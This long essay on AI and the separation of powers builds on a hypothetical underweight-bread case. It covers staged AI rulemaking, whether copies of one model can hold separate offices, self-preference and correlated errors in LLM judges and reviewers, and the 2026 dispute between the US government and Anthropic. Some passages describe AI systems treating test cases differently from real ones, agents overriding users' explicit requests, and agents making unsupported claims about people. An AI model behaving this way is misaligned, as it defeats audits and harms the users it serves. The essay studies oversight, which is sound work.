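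In the staged design, the system drafts a text that sets the minimum at 800 grams and lists the fines. It publishes the text and waits ninety days. When Miller's loaves then average 740 grams, it sends him a charge that cites the text and the measurements, and gives him two weeks to answer. It then decides the case, explains its decision by citing the published text, and deducts the listed fine.

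The direct design resembles Bentham's cadi, except that it has better data, while the staged design resembles the more orderly of the two Hobbesian rulers, who holds every power but uses each one separately.

Some convenient services already shorten the stages. Abu Dhabi's government app, TAMM, pays users' parking fines "sometimes before you ask", according to *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026). The app does not decide who owes a fine, but a driver who learns of a fine only after paying it is less likely to contest it.

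### Which stages would be real?

The staged design can carry out some parts of Waldron's ten-part sequence as well as any ministry. It can only imitate others.

| Stage | Can the staged design meet it? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, debate and vote | It can write clear wording but only imitate the debate and the vote | Elected people could have rejected the text |
| Publication and time to adjust | Yes | No fines for loaves baked before the starting date |
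| Common method of inspection | Yes | The method is public, and equal weights lead to equal charges |
| Charge | Yes | The charge does not change after Miller has answered it |
| Hearing | Possibly | A good defence changes the result |
| Decision with reasons | Possibly | A change in the rule's text changes the result |
| Enforcement | Yes | The deduction matches the decision |

The system could simulate a debate among a thousand bakers, millers and customers, and might find objections that a real assembly would miss. But the simulated participants do not have to live under the rule, and no voter chose them or can remove them. Mei and Broyde argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) that when algorithms allocate benefits or process immigration claims, they perform "acts of rule", which the people must authorise through representative institutions. By that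 standard, the staged design fails when the system writes the rule, even if the rule is sensible.

The hearing and the reasons are harder to assess. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that played no part in producing its answer, so reading its decisions is not enough. But an auditor can run the same case again with one thing changed:

- **The defence.** Add proof that the scales in Miller's shop were faulty. The result should change.
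- **The rule.** Replace 800 grams with 700 in the text. Miller's loaves are now lawful, so the system should acquit him.
- **An irrelevant fact.** Add that his shop displays an opposition flag. The result should stay the same.

If the system convicts Miller under both versions of the text, the text does not decide his case, even if every decision quotes it. Nobody could test a magistrate this way, because the magistrate would remember the first trial. But the test can mislead if the system recognises test cases and handles them differently from real ones, or if the auditor tests a version of the system that is no longer in use.

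These tests also show only that Miller's answer can affect the result. Someone who values hearings as a form of respect may object that respect requires a person to listen. For a small fine, the realistic alternative is often a form letter from an official who has barely read the file, and a system that responds to Miller's argument seems no less respectful. The objection is stronger when Miller could lose his shop.

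### Can a system bind itself?

The staged design has the same weakness as Hobbes's sovereign, who could free himself from any law. Suppose Miller proves that his loaves weighed 810 grams when they left the oven. The system could amend the text overnight, or keep the text and decide that "weight" had always meant the weight of a cold loaf. Either way, it would decide the verdict first and fit the rule to it, which is the danger *The Royalists Defence* warned of when a judge can also legislate.

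The system owns no bakery, so it lacks the private interest that worried Locke, although the people who direct it may have such an interest. But if its builders trained it to reduce the number of underweight loaves, it may favour whichever reading of the text gives the lowest count.

One reply is that engineers can lock the text so that the system has no means of editing it. This is a stronger restraint than a king's oath, which the king can break. However, whoever controls access to the text can still change it, so Hobbes's argument applies to that person or company. The system can also still reinterpret the words of a locked text.

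Logging each version of the system makes reinterpretation easier to detect. This matters more for AI than for human officials, because a model's reading of a rule can shift when its provider installs an update, even if nobody decided to change that reading. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that when an update amounts to amending the rule a system applies, the agency should have to go through a new legal process. Suppose the old version did not count seeded bread as a "standard loaf" and the new version does. Under the proposal, bakers could get notice and a chance to object before the new version fined anyone. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to require this process, since one update may slightly alter thousands of readings. A log also restrains the system only if someone outside can read it and reverse the decision.

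Human enactment is the best answer to overnight amendment. If an elected assembly must vote on every text and every change, the system can only propose. This also provides the authorisation that Mei and Broyde demand. But it returns the legislative function to people, so one system no longer performs all three. It also depends on how carefully the members read, since an assembly that passes forty machine-drafted laws in an afternoon has exercised little judgment of its own. Even after a careful vote, the system could misread the text, and its misreading would stand unless a separate court could correct it.

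Engineers can therefore make a single system very predictable. But Miller, like the subjects of the orderly Hobbesian ruler, could not hold it to its own rule.

### Law in text and law in code

Writing the rule as a computer program would leave much less room for reinterpretation. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt examined the drawbacks of doing so in *Code-driven Law* (2020). Modern law consists of text, so somebody has to decide what "weight" means in a particular case, and somebody has to act on that decision. Hildebrandt values the ambiguity of ordinary language, which programmers may regard as a defect, because it lets people contest an official's reading and lets courts adapt a rule to cases that its drafters did not foresee.

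When law takes the form of code, making, applying and enforcing a rule can become one operation. Suppose every bakery's till is programmed to refuse the sale of any loaf under 800 grams. The programmer had to decide whether the limit applied to hot or cold weight, and in doing so did part of a court's work before any case arose. When a baker puts a 799-gram loaf on the scale, the till locks. Under a written law, the baker could have sold the loaf and defended the sale afterwards, but here there is no trial at which to offer a defence. Hildebrandt describes such law as freezing the future, because the people who write it have to settle in advance what it will mean.

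She treats systems that learn from data separately and worries that they project the patterns of past decisions onto new cases. Language models complicate the contrast. Unlike the till, a model can respond to an argument about hot loaves, but it can also enforce its reading in every bakery within seconds. The staged design therefore has to deliberately restore the delay by blocking any deduction until Miller has had time to answer.

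Some lawyers want more law that works at the speed of software, at least for AI agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent to digital legal instruments that software evaluates under current law as the agent acts. They argue that courts are too slow to govern agents that act in large numbers without human review. Blocking an act in advance is easier to defend when the software stops a machine rather than a person, though the owner of a wrongly blocked agent would still want a way to contest the decision.

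### Governments that use AI to draft and apply rules

Current projects mostly use AI to draft rules or to check cases against them, and leave the final decision to people. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious legislative programme. In November, the Dubai newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) reported a speech on its progress by Maryam Al Hammadi, a minister and the cabinet's secretary general. The system is still in development. The government hopes to offer it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, and aims to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70 per cent.

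The system will link laws with court rulings and public services, like the plan the cabinet approved in 2025. It will also draw on public opinion, propose drafts for specialists to review, track enforcement and measure the effects of laws in real time. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, and said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a mistaken or biased decision.

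A federal decree-law now limits such uses. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir) reports that federal bodies may use AI in making decisions, but AI may not exercise their discretionary powers. It may only analyse and recommend. The bodies must tell people when AI has played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences, and people keep their existing rights to challenge it. The law's effect will depend largely on what counts as discretion. Choosing the minimum weight for a loaf involves discretion, while comparing 740 grams with 800 does not. Deciding whether a seeded loaf is a standard loaf falls somewhere in between.

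Abu Dhabi already has a pilot that resembles the bread case. It converts regulations into a form AI can read and uses OpenAI's models to check food-import applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it and that officials make the final decisions.

The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in thirty days, and thought Gemini should take no more than twenty minutes to write one. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed regulation, but one employee noticed that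 the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

Several human steps remain in the American procedure. Staff check the draft, a White House office reviews it, the public can usually comment, and people can challenge the final rule in court. The first check depends on capable staff, however, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) carried a warning from former federal officials that courts might overturn actions associated with AI.

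Challengers first have to know that an agency used AI. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that US agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge using it for specific rules. AI text can go undetected, so people affected by a rule cannot tell whether officials made the policy decisions in it. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with drafting but thinks humans should make the policy decisions.

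### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Nizov (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Influence on Structure of Power*, expects AI to erode the separation of powers by concentrating decisions in opaque systems, mostly inside the executive. Nizov proposes dividing authority by subject expertise instead of by branch. In the bread case, that could produce a board of experts that makes the rules, inspects the bakeries and tries the bakers, so the proposal risks giving up separation of functions altogether. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar fears in Washington that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

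Caputo, by contrast, argues that AI could make government easier to follow. Government by human experts is already hard to follow. The latest revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. AI could put such material into plain terms and identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, at a cost that courts, Congress and ordinary citizens could afford. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants each system used in an official action to have a dossier that records its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts, which once deferred to agencies' expertise, would instead defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

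A logged system could help Miller. If a human inspector chose his bakery because of the opposition flag, the real reason may exist only in the inspector's head. A logged system records its inputs, and an auditor can remove the flag and run the selection again. But the records will exist only if the law requires them, and Dooling's account of American practice suggests that agencies will not volunteer them.

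Courts that defer to audits could also leave individual mistakes uncorrected. A system with a low error rate might pass its audit easily, and a court that trusted the audit might be slow to reopen Miller's case.

Caputo treats the ability to understand a decision as a precondition of accountability, but accountability also requires somebody to act on what they learn. In Caputo's scheme, courts, Congress and the public do that. If one system also heard every complaint against itself, then even if it published a complete dossier and Miller found the error in his case, he could take it only to that system.

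## Can copies of one AI model hold separate offices?

A second system could hear Miller's complaint, and the easiest to set up would be another copy of the first. Suppose one instance of a model drafts the bread law, a second charges Miller, and a third hears his defence, and they communicate only through the case file. A ban on holding two offices works by counting bodies. These instances have no bodies, so someone has to decide what to count instead.

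### How many officeholders?

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, or "thread", rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He compares this to *Severance*, a television series about employees who cannot remember their home lives at work or their work at home.

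*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons for not identifying an AI agent with a model or with hardware. A model is a mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to be a single agent. Hardware is also unsuitable, because one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can process many conversations at once.

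Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count "virtual instances", each of which is one model running through one conversation. If a provider replaced the model between Miller's hearing and the verdict, the same magistrate would hear and decide the case on Chalmers's view, but on Beckmann and Butlin's view a new magistrate would decide it from the transcript.

Other theories count individuals by character. Language models usually adopt a persona, such as a helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin think an individual might be a persona of a model rather than a single conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) places the mind in the character that appears in a conversation, even if several models take turns producing it.

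Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would count AI agents by their goals, because they want the law to deter those agents from doing harm. They imagine identical twins, one of whom gets the blame for whatever either does. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, the law must tell them apart, since punishing her sister will not deter her. But if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

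| What to count | Officeholders among the three copies |
|---|---|
| Models | One |
| Pieces of hardware | Any number, and it may change during a case |
| Conversations (threads or virtual instances) | Three |
| Personas of a model | One, unless their instructions create different personas |
| Sets of goals | One if the copies share their goals, up to three if they do not |

None of these theories is about public office, and the right way to count copies may depend on the purpose of counting them. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, suggests that courts may need doctrines on when to treat instances of the same model as identical actors. For separation of persons, such a doctrine should depend on why government needs separate officials and whether the differences between copies meet those needs.

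### What can differ between copies

Running copies as separate processes is the easiest kind of separation to verify, but it achieves the least. Two processes that receive the same file and instructions will normally give the same answer if engineers turn off the randomness in how the model chooses words, so the second answer is not an independent check on the first.

Separate memories are more useful. Graham Dorey could not forget that he had presided when Guernsey adopted the plan in McGonnell's case, but a new instance has no earlier proceedings to remember. The magistrate copy has not seen the inspector copy's private notes or committed itself to the view that Miller is guilty. But the copies' memories differ only in what has happened since each started running, and both copies have everything the model learned in training.

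Separate instructions can make copies behave differently, though not always. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to share resources to complete eight jobs. With two models, the groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent was given a different private number, compared with between 5 and 6 when the agents had no number or all had the same one. Agents on a third model made the same choice every time, whatever number they received.

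Interests are harder to assess. An instance owns no bakery and draws no salary, but it can pursue goals. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training, its instructions, its memories and its situation, and doubt that anyone fully controls the result. The state could tell the inspector copy to find underweight loaves and the magistrate copy to reach correct verdicts. The copies would then have different tasks, but any goal that came from training would still influence both.

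Copies of one model can differ in everything except their training. If engineers trained the magistrate copy further on court records, it would become a different, though closely related, model.

### Judging a copy's work

The rule that nobody should judge their own case is partly meant to stop judges from profiting or gaining power through their rulings. The copy acting as magistrate gains neither money nor power by convicting Miller, but it may find the charge convincing merely because it would have written the same one.

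Researchers have tested for this bias, called self-preference, by having models grade answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Each model favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers made little difference, so removing the inspector copy's name from the charge would probably not protect Miller.

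Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was correct. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering, but did so less when they reasoned at length before deciding. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of an equally capable model. Without this comparison, confusion about hard questions can look like favouritism.

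In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections rather than written answers, so that a familiar style could not influence them. The models' bias towards their own work disappeared when they did not know who had made a selection. But they scored a selection higher when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, whoever had really made it. The wording of the case file might therefore affect the verdict, and Miller could be worse off if the magistrate copy reads that "you" brought the charge.

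Using a different model as magistrate would help only in part. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges generally gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The average correlation was 0.84, and a weaker link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

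Trying a baker differs from grading an exam answer because a magistrate also hears a defence. But a defence helps only if the magistrate can recognise its merit. If the model is wrong about how bread loses weight, both copies will make the same mistake, and the magistrate copy may dismiss Miller's argument for the same reason the inspector copy ignored it.

### Habits of office

Human inspectors and magistrates develop different habits through their work, and copies of a model could get theirs from instructions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an assigned role changes what a copy does. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program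 was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap did not always grow with capability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

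The programmers tended to stay within their assigned tasks. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. Roles can therefore change how copies of one model behave, but here they made the copies leave a danger for someone else to deal with.

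Having the copies review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to put the safety requirements in writing and appoint one copy as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program.

This suggests that a magistrate copy needs an explicit duty to look for unfair charges and the authority to dismiss them, since a general instruction to review the file may achieve little. The evidence is indirect, because the members of these teams shared a goal, whereas a magistrate must be ready to oppose an inspector.

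*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to that situation by giving each agent a different user to serve. In 77 scenarios, the agents competed for shared resources, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Teams usually did worse for the group than a single agent serving everybody. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget and could message one another, they achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent. With another model, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

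Better instructions could reverse the result. At the clinic, new rules on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

The study measured how well agents served a group of users, and separating offices in a constitution means deliberately accepting some loss of coordination, so these results do not show that one system should handle Miller's whole case. Other findings are more relevant to courts. In tasks such as a shared food order, at least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, so agents on the same model do not automatically take one another's side. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. A magistrate copy should therefore examine the scale readings itself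 rather than accept the inspector copy's summary.

### A different answer

Another argument for separate persons is that only someone else can refuse an official's request. Engineers can easily give the magistrate copy the power to refuse by blocking every fine until it approves. But this power protects Miller only if the magistrate copy sometimes disagrees with the copy requesting the fine. Disagreement is unlikely if the copies' errors are highly correlated, meaning that they are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

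Even different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

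Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm used an AI model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but the twenty decisions gave them far fewer than twenty independent chances.

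*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in legal questions, where models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, so on about 14 per cent of questions the majority outvoted a model that was right.

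### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers examine every fine, and any one of them can stop it. Each reviewer misses 20 per cent of abuses. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same abuse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If their errors are identical, the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed, so the probability stays at 20 per cent.

For cases in between, suppose that with probability *r* the reviewers share a single result, and that otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then *r*, and the probability that all three miss an abuse is

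0.2*r* + 0.008(1 − *r*).

| Correlation *r* | Abuses that all three miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 104 |
| 1 | 200 |

A moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of having several reviewers. At *r* = 0.5, 10.4 per cent of abuses get past all three reviewers, and adding more of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. Two independent reviewers would miss only 4 per cent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar limit for majority votes in a mathematical model of committees. They also studied 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Their predictions explained 96.7 per cent of the variation in committee performance when they allowed for shared errors, and 84.0 per cent when they assumed independence.

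The formula depends on how the reviewers come to share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails. If each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of abuses and *r* is 0.5, any two of them both miss 12 per cent, but the share that all three miss could be anywhere between 4 and 12 per cent. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates are also not values of *r*, because they count only cases in which both models were wrong.

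When any one reviewer can stop a fine, independent reviewers will block more lawful fines than identical ones. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of lawful fines, three identical reviewers will block 5 per cent of them, while three independent reviewers will block about 14 per cent.

Human officials also make correlated errors. Magistrates who went to the same schools, read the same newspapers or belong to the same party may all overlook the same abuse, and the formula applies to them too. Goel and colleagues note that human interviewers also favour candidates who resemble them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models gave more similar responses to creative tasks than people did, but this result is weak evidence of how often magistrates miss the same injustice.

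Copies could still do better than people if each copy is accurate enough. Three identical copies that each miss 2 per cent of abuses will together miss 2 per cent, far fewer than three human reviewers who each miss 20 per cent and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. But a further review by the same model is unlikely to help anyone whose case falls within that 2 per cent. If the model misunderstands seeded bread, for example, every baker of seeded loaves may lose at every stage.

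### Blame and dismissal

Separate officeholders also make it easier to trace a mistake to the rule, the inspection or the judgment. Copies can serve this purpose well if each keeps its own record. An investigator can rerun the magistrate copy with corrected scale readings and learn whether the inspection or the judgment was at fault. But a copy may have no motive to expose another copy's mistakes unless its instructions give it one.

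A mistake is harder to correct if it came from training than if it came from bad instructions. If the inspector copy had bad instructions, officials can rewrite them and leave the magistrate copy alone. If the fault came from training, the inspector copy will still have it after a restart, and so will the magistrate copy. Replacing the model in only one office would leave the fault in the others, so the government would have to replace the drafter, the inspector and the magistrate together.

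## One AI provider serving legislature, executive and courts

A government that has to replace a model in every office at once needs another supplier. This problem arose in the United States in 2026, when the president ordered agencies to stop using a model that the government's purchasing agency had offered to Congress and the courts six months earlier.

### The agreement and the ban

GSA, the purchasing agency, negotiated the August 2025 offer of up to a year's access to Anthropic's Claude for $1. Agencies could order from GSA's schedule, but Congress and the courts had to buy through their own contracts.

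The agreement broke down over a separate military contract. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that officials usually apply to foreign adversaries. GSA ended the $1 agreement the same day (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*).

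On 26 March a federal court suspended the president's order, and GSA put Claude back on its schedule. In August the same court ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But Hegseth had also used a second statute, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his designation under that statute by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that it probably would.

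Agencies outside the Pentagon have kept buying Claude. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October GSA replaced the $1 price with a 40 per cent discount for agencies.

### What Congress and the courts use

Trump's order covered agencies, but each chamber of Congress decides which tools its own staff may use. House staff could still use Claude in March, soon after the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. In June the House list had ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and the Senate list had all of these except Claude, according to Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff and spoke to Tews (2026) for *Can Congress Use AI?*. The Senate memo approving the other three, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT,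 and Copilot* printed in full, does not mention Claude, so it is no evidence that the president's order influenced the Senate.

It is also unclear whether Congress ever got the $1 price. The House Speaker's office said that such offers applied to Congress, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). But spending records analysed by POPVOX, a civic technology company, include 38 House payments for Claude between January 2025 and March 2026, averaging about $350. At least some offices paid ordinary prices, so their access did not depend on GSA.

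Less is public about the courts. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom began using AI in 2024 for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and that a District of Columbia court used ChatGPT in 2025 to work out what counts as common knowledge. According to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, two federal district judges had to withdraw orders that their clerks and interns had drafted with AI and that contained factual errors. It is unclear whether any federal court took up the Claude offer, and so lost anything when GSA cancelled it.

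### Influence over drafts and research

In the summer of 2026, a summary of a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill appeared in the public record with "Claude responded" in its first line. A House aide had pasted in the chatbot's answer. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that other aides use AI to write amendments to spending bills and that a subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing.

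Using one AI provider for all three branches mainly threatens separation of persons. If the assembly's staff, the ministry and the magistrate at John Miller's trial all ask one model what "weight" means, they remain separate officeholders but get their reading of the law from one source. The provider, which belongs to no branch, can also change that reading in all three offices with one update.

A product's settings can also affect political work. The House version of Copilot does not write criticism of parties, politicians or political groups. The rule applies equally to both parties, but criticism is a larger part of an opposition's job than of a governing party's.

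There is strong evidence that staff use these tools for substantive work, but little evidence that a provider's design has changed a law or a verdict. House rules forbid using AI to finalise legislation, and members and judges can reject a draft. But most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House had enforced them.

### Access to confidential work

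A legislative committee investigating a ministry's raids on bakeries might use a chatbot to plan its questions. If the chatbot's provider could read the plans and also had a large contract with the ministry, it would have a reason to pass them to the ministry. A court's draft judgment against the ministry would be just as sensitive. Such leaks would threaten checks and balances, since an investigation works badly when its target knows the questions in advance.

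No public evidence shows that a provider has done this. The Senate memo says that anything staff share with Copilot stays inside a secure government system, and that Copilot does not search the Senate's files or email on its own. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) says agencies would keep "complete control over their data".

Such promises can be relied on only as far as they can be verified, and they do not cover staff who use private accounts. One Republican aide exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. A former senior House aide said of his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude, "We just had a free-for-all." There is therefore good evidence that confidential material reaches providers, though none that they have misused it.

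### Withdrawal of service

The government cut off the provider in February, but the effects give some idea of what would happen if a provider withdrew. The health department had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it would buy more without a competition, because only Claude could meet its needs (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, took this as an admission of dependence and doubted that fairly general chatbot services had to come from one company. Her doubt seems justified, because the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had begun moving its chatbot from Claude to Gemini after the president's order.

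Losing access to AI threatens checks and balances if it leaves a legislature or court unable to keep up with the executive. Congress adopted AI quickly partly to avoid falling behind. A person familiar with House operations told the Post that the House could not oversee the executive effectively if it did. For now, the evidence of dependence on AI is about agencies. Congressional staff mostly use chatbots to save time, and could do the same work more slowly without them.

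A provider that can withdraw can also set conditions. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance resembled an inspector's refusal to record a false weight, and it might have protected some of the same people. But the law defines an inspector's duties, whereas a company chooses which uses to refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. This is a fair worry if a government has only one supplier. If it has several, a company that refuses is turning down a sale and cannot veto policy.

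### Pressure from one branch

An executive that cannot give orders to Congress or the courts might still influence the company that supplies their AI. This also threatens checks and balances, because a legislature or court that relies on the company would lose some of its independence from the branch it is supposed to check.

The evidence of pressure on Anthropic is strong. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record for its actions as "slim". Officials had produced almost all of it within two days, and the day after they completed the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" on contract terms, according to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*. That remark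 is odd if officials believed the company was a security risk. The appeals court majority nonetheless held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Even if that ruling stands, lawful pressure could make a provider give in.

The evidence that this pressure reached the other branches is weak. House staff still had Claude in August, and a court blocked much of what the executive had done. A court that itself relied on Claude would have had a stake in the outcome.

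Pressure could reach Congress and the courts less visibly if a provider changed the model it sells to everyone. FedScoop reported that GSA officials linked the 2025 AI contracts to the administration's aim of preventing "ideological bias" in models. GSA has since drafted a contract clause with "unbiased AI principles", to which several technology companies objected (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). If a provider met such a requirement by retraining its only model, a senator investigating the executive would be using a product adjusted to the executive's idea of neutrality.

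The provider would also have a financial reason to satisfy the executive first. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while POPVOX identified about $13,400 in House payments for Claude.

### Office software and legal databases

The branches of government have long shared suppliers. Legal databases serve judges, agencies and congressional lawyers, and the House ran on Microsoft software before it bought Copilot. POPVOX found that the House paid Microsoft about $2.2 million over the fifteen months, compared with about $157,000 for identifiable AI tools. A sceptic might say that if the separation of powers survived a common supplier of word processors, it can survive a common supplier of chatbots.

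The comparison holds well for confidential work and withdrawal of service. A company that hosts a court's email can already see far more than most chatbots do, and would cause more disruption by shutting it off. Governments have accepted these risks for decades, using contracts and security rules to manage them. An executive branch could also pressure an office software company much as one pressured Anthropic.

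It is less convincing for drafts and research. A legal database gives the ministry and the magistrate the same text of the bread law, and each interprets it. The order of the search results may influence them, but they can check the statute themselves. A chatbot also interprets the law for them. If the assembly, the ministry and the court all bought their scales from one company, Miller could expose a fault by putting a known weight on the pan. He has no such test for a model's output that a seeded loaf is a "standard loaf".

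### Purchasing, plural supply, public models and audit

No single remedy deals with all four kinds of influence.

| Remedy | Drafts and research | Confidential work | Withdrawal | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate purchasing | Little help | Each branch can set its own terms | Little help if all choose one company | One branch cannot cancel another's contract |
| Several providers | Helps if branches rely on different models | More companies each see some of it | Helps | Helps unless the executive presses them all |
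| Publicly owned model | Depends on who trains it | Keeps it from companies | Protects against companies | Worse if the executive runs the model |
| Audit | Can detect a slant | Can detect leaks | No help | Can detect changes to a model |

Separate purchasing already exists, which helps explain why House offices could keep Claude when agencies could not. But a branch that buys separately can still borrow another's standards. The Committee on House Administration (2024) said it aimed to tie the House's AI strategy closely to documents that included executive orders and guidance from the president's budget office.

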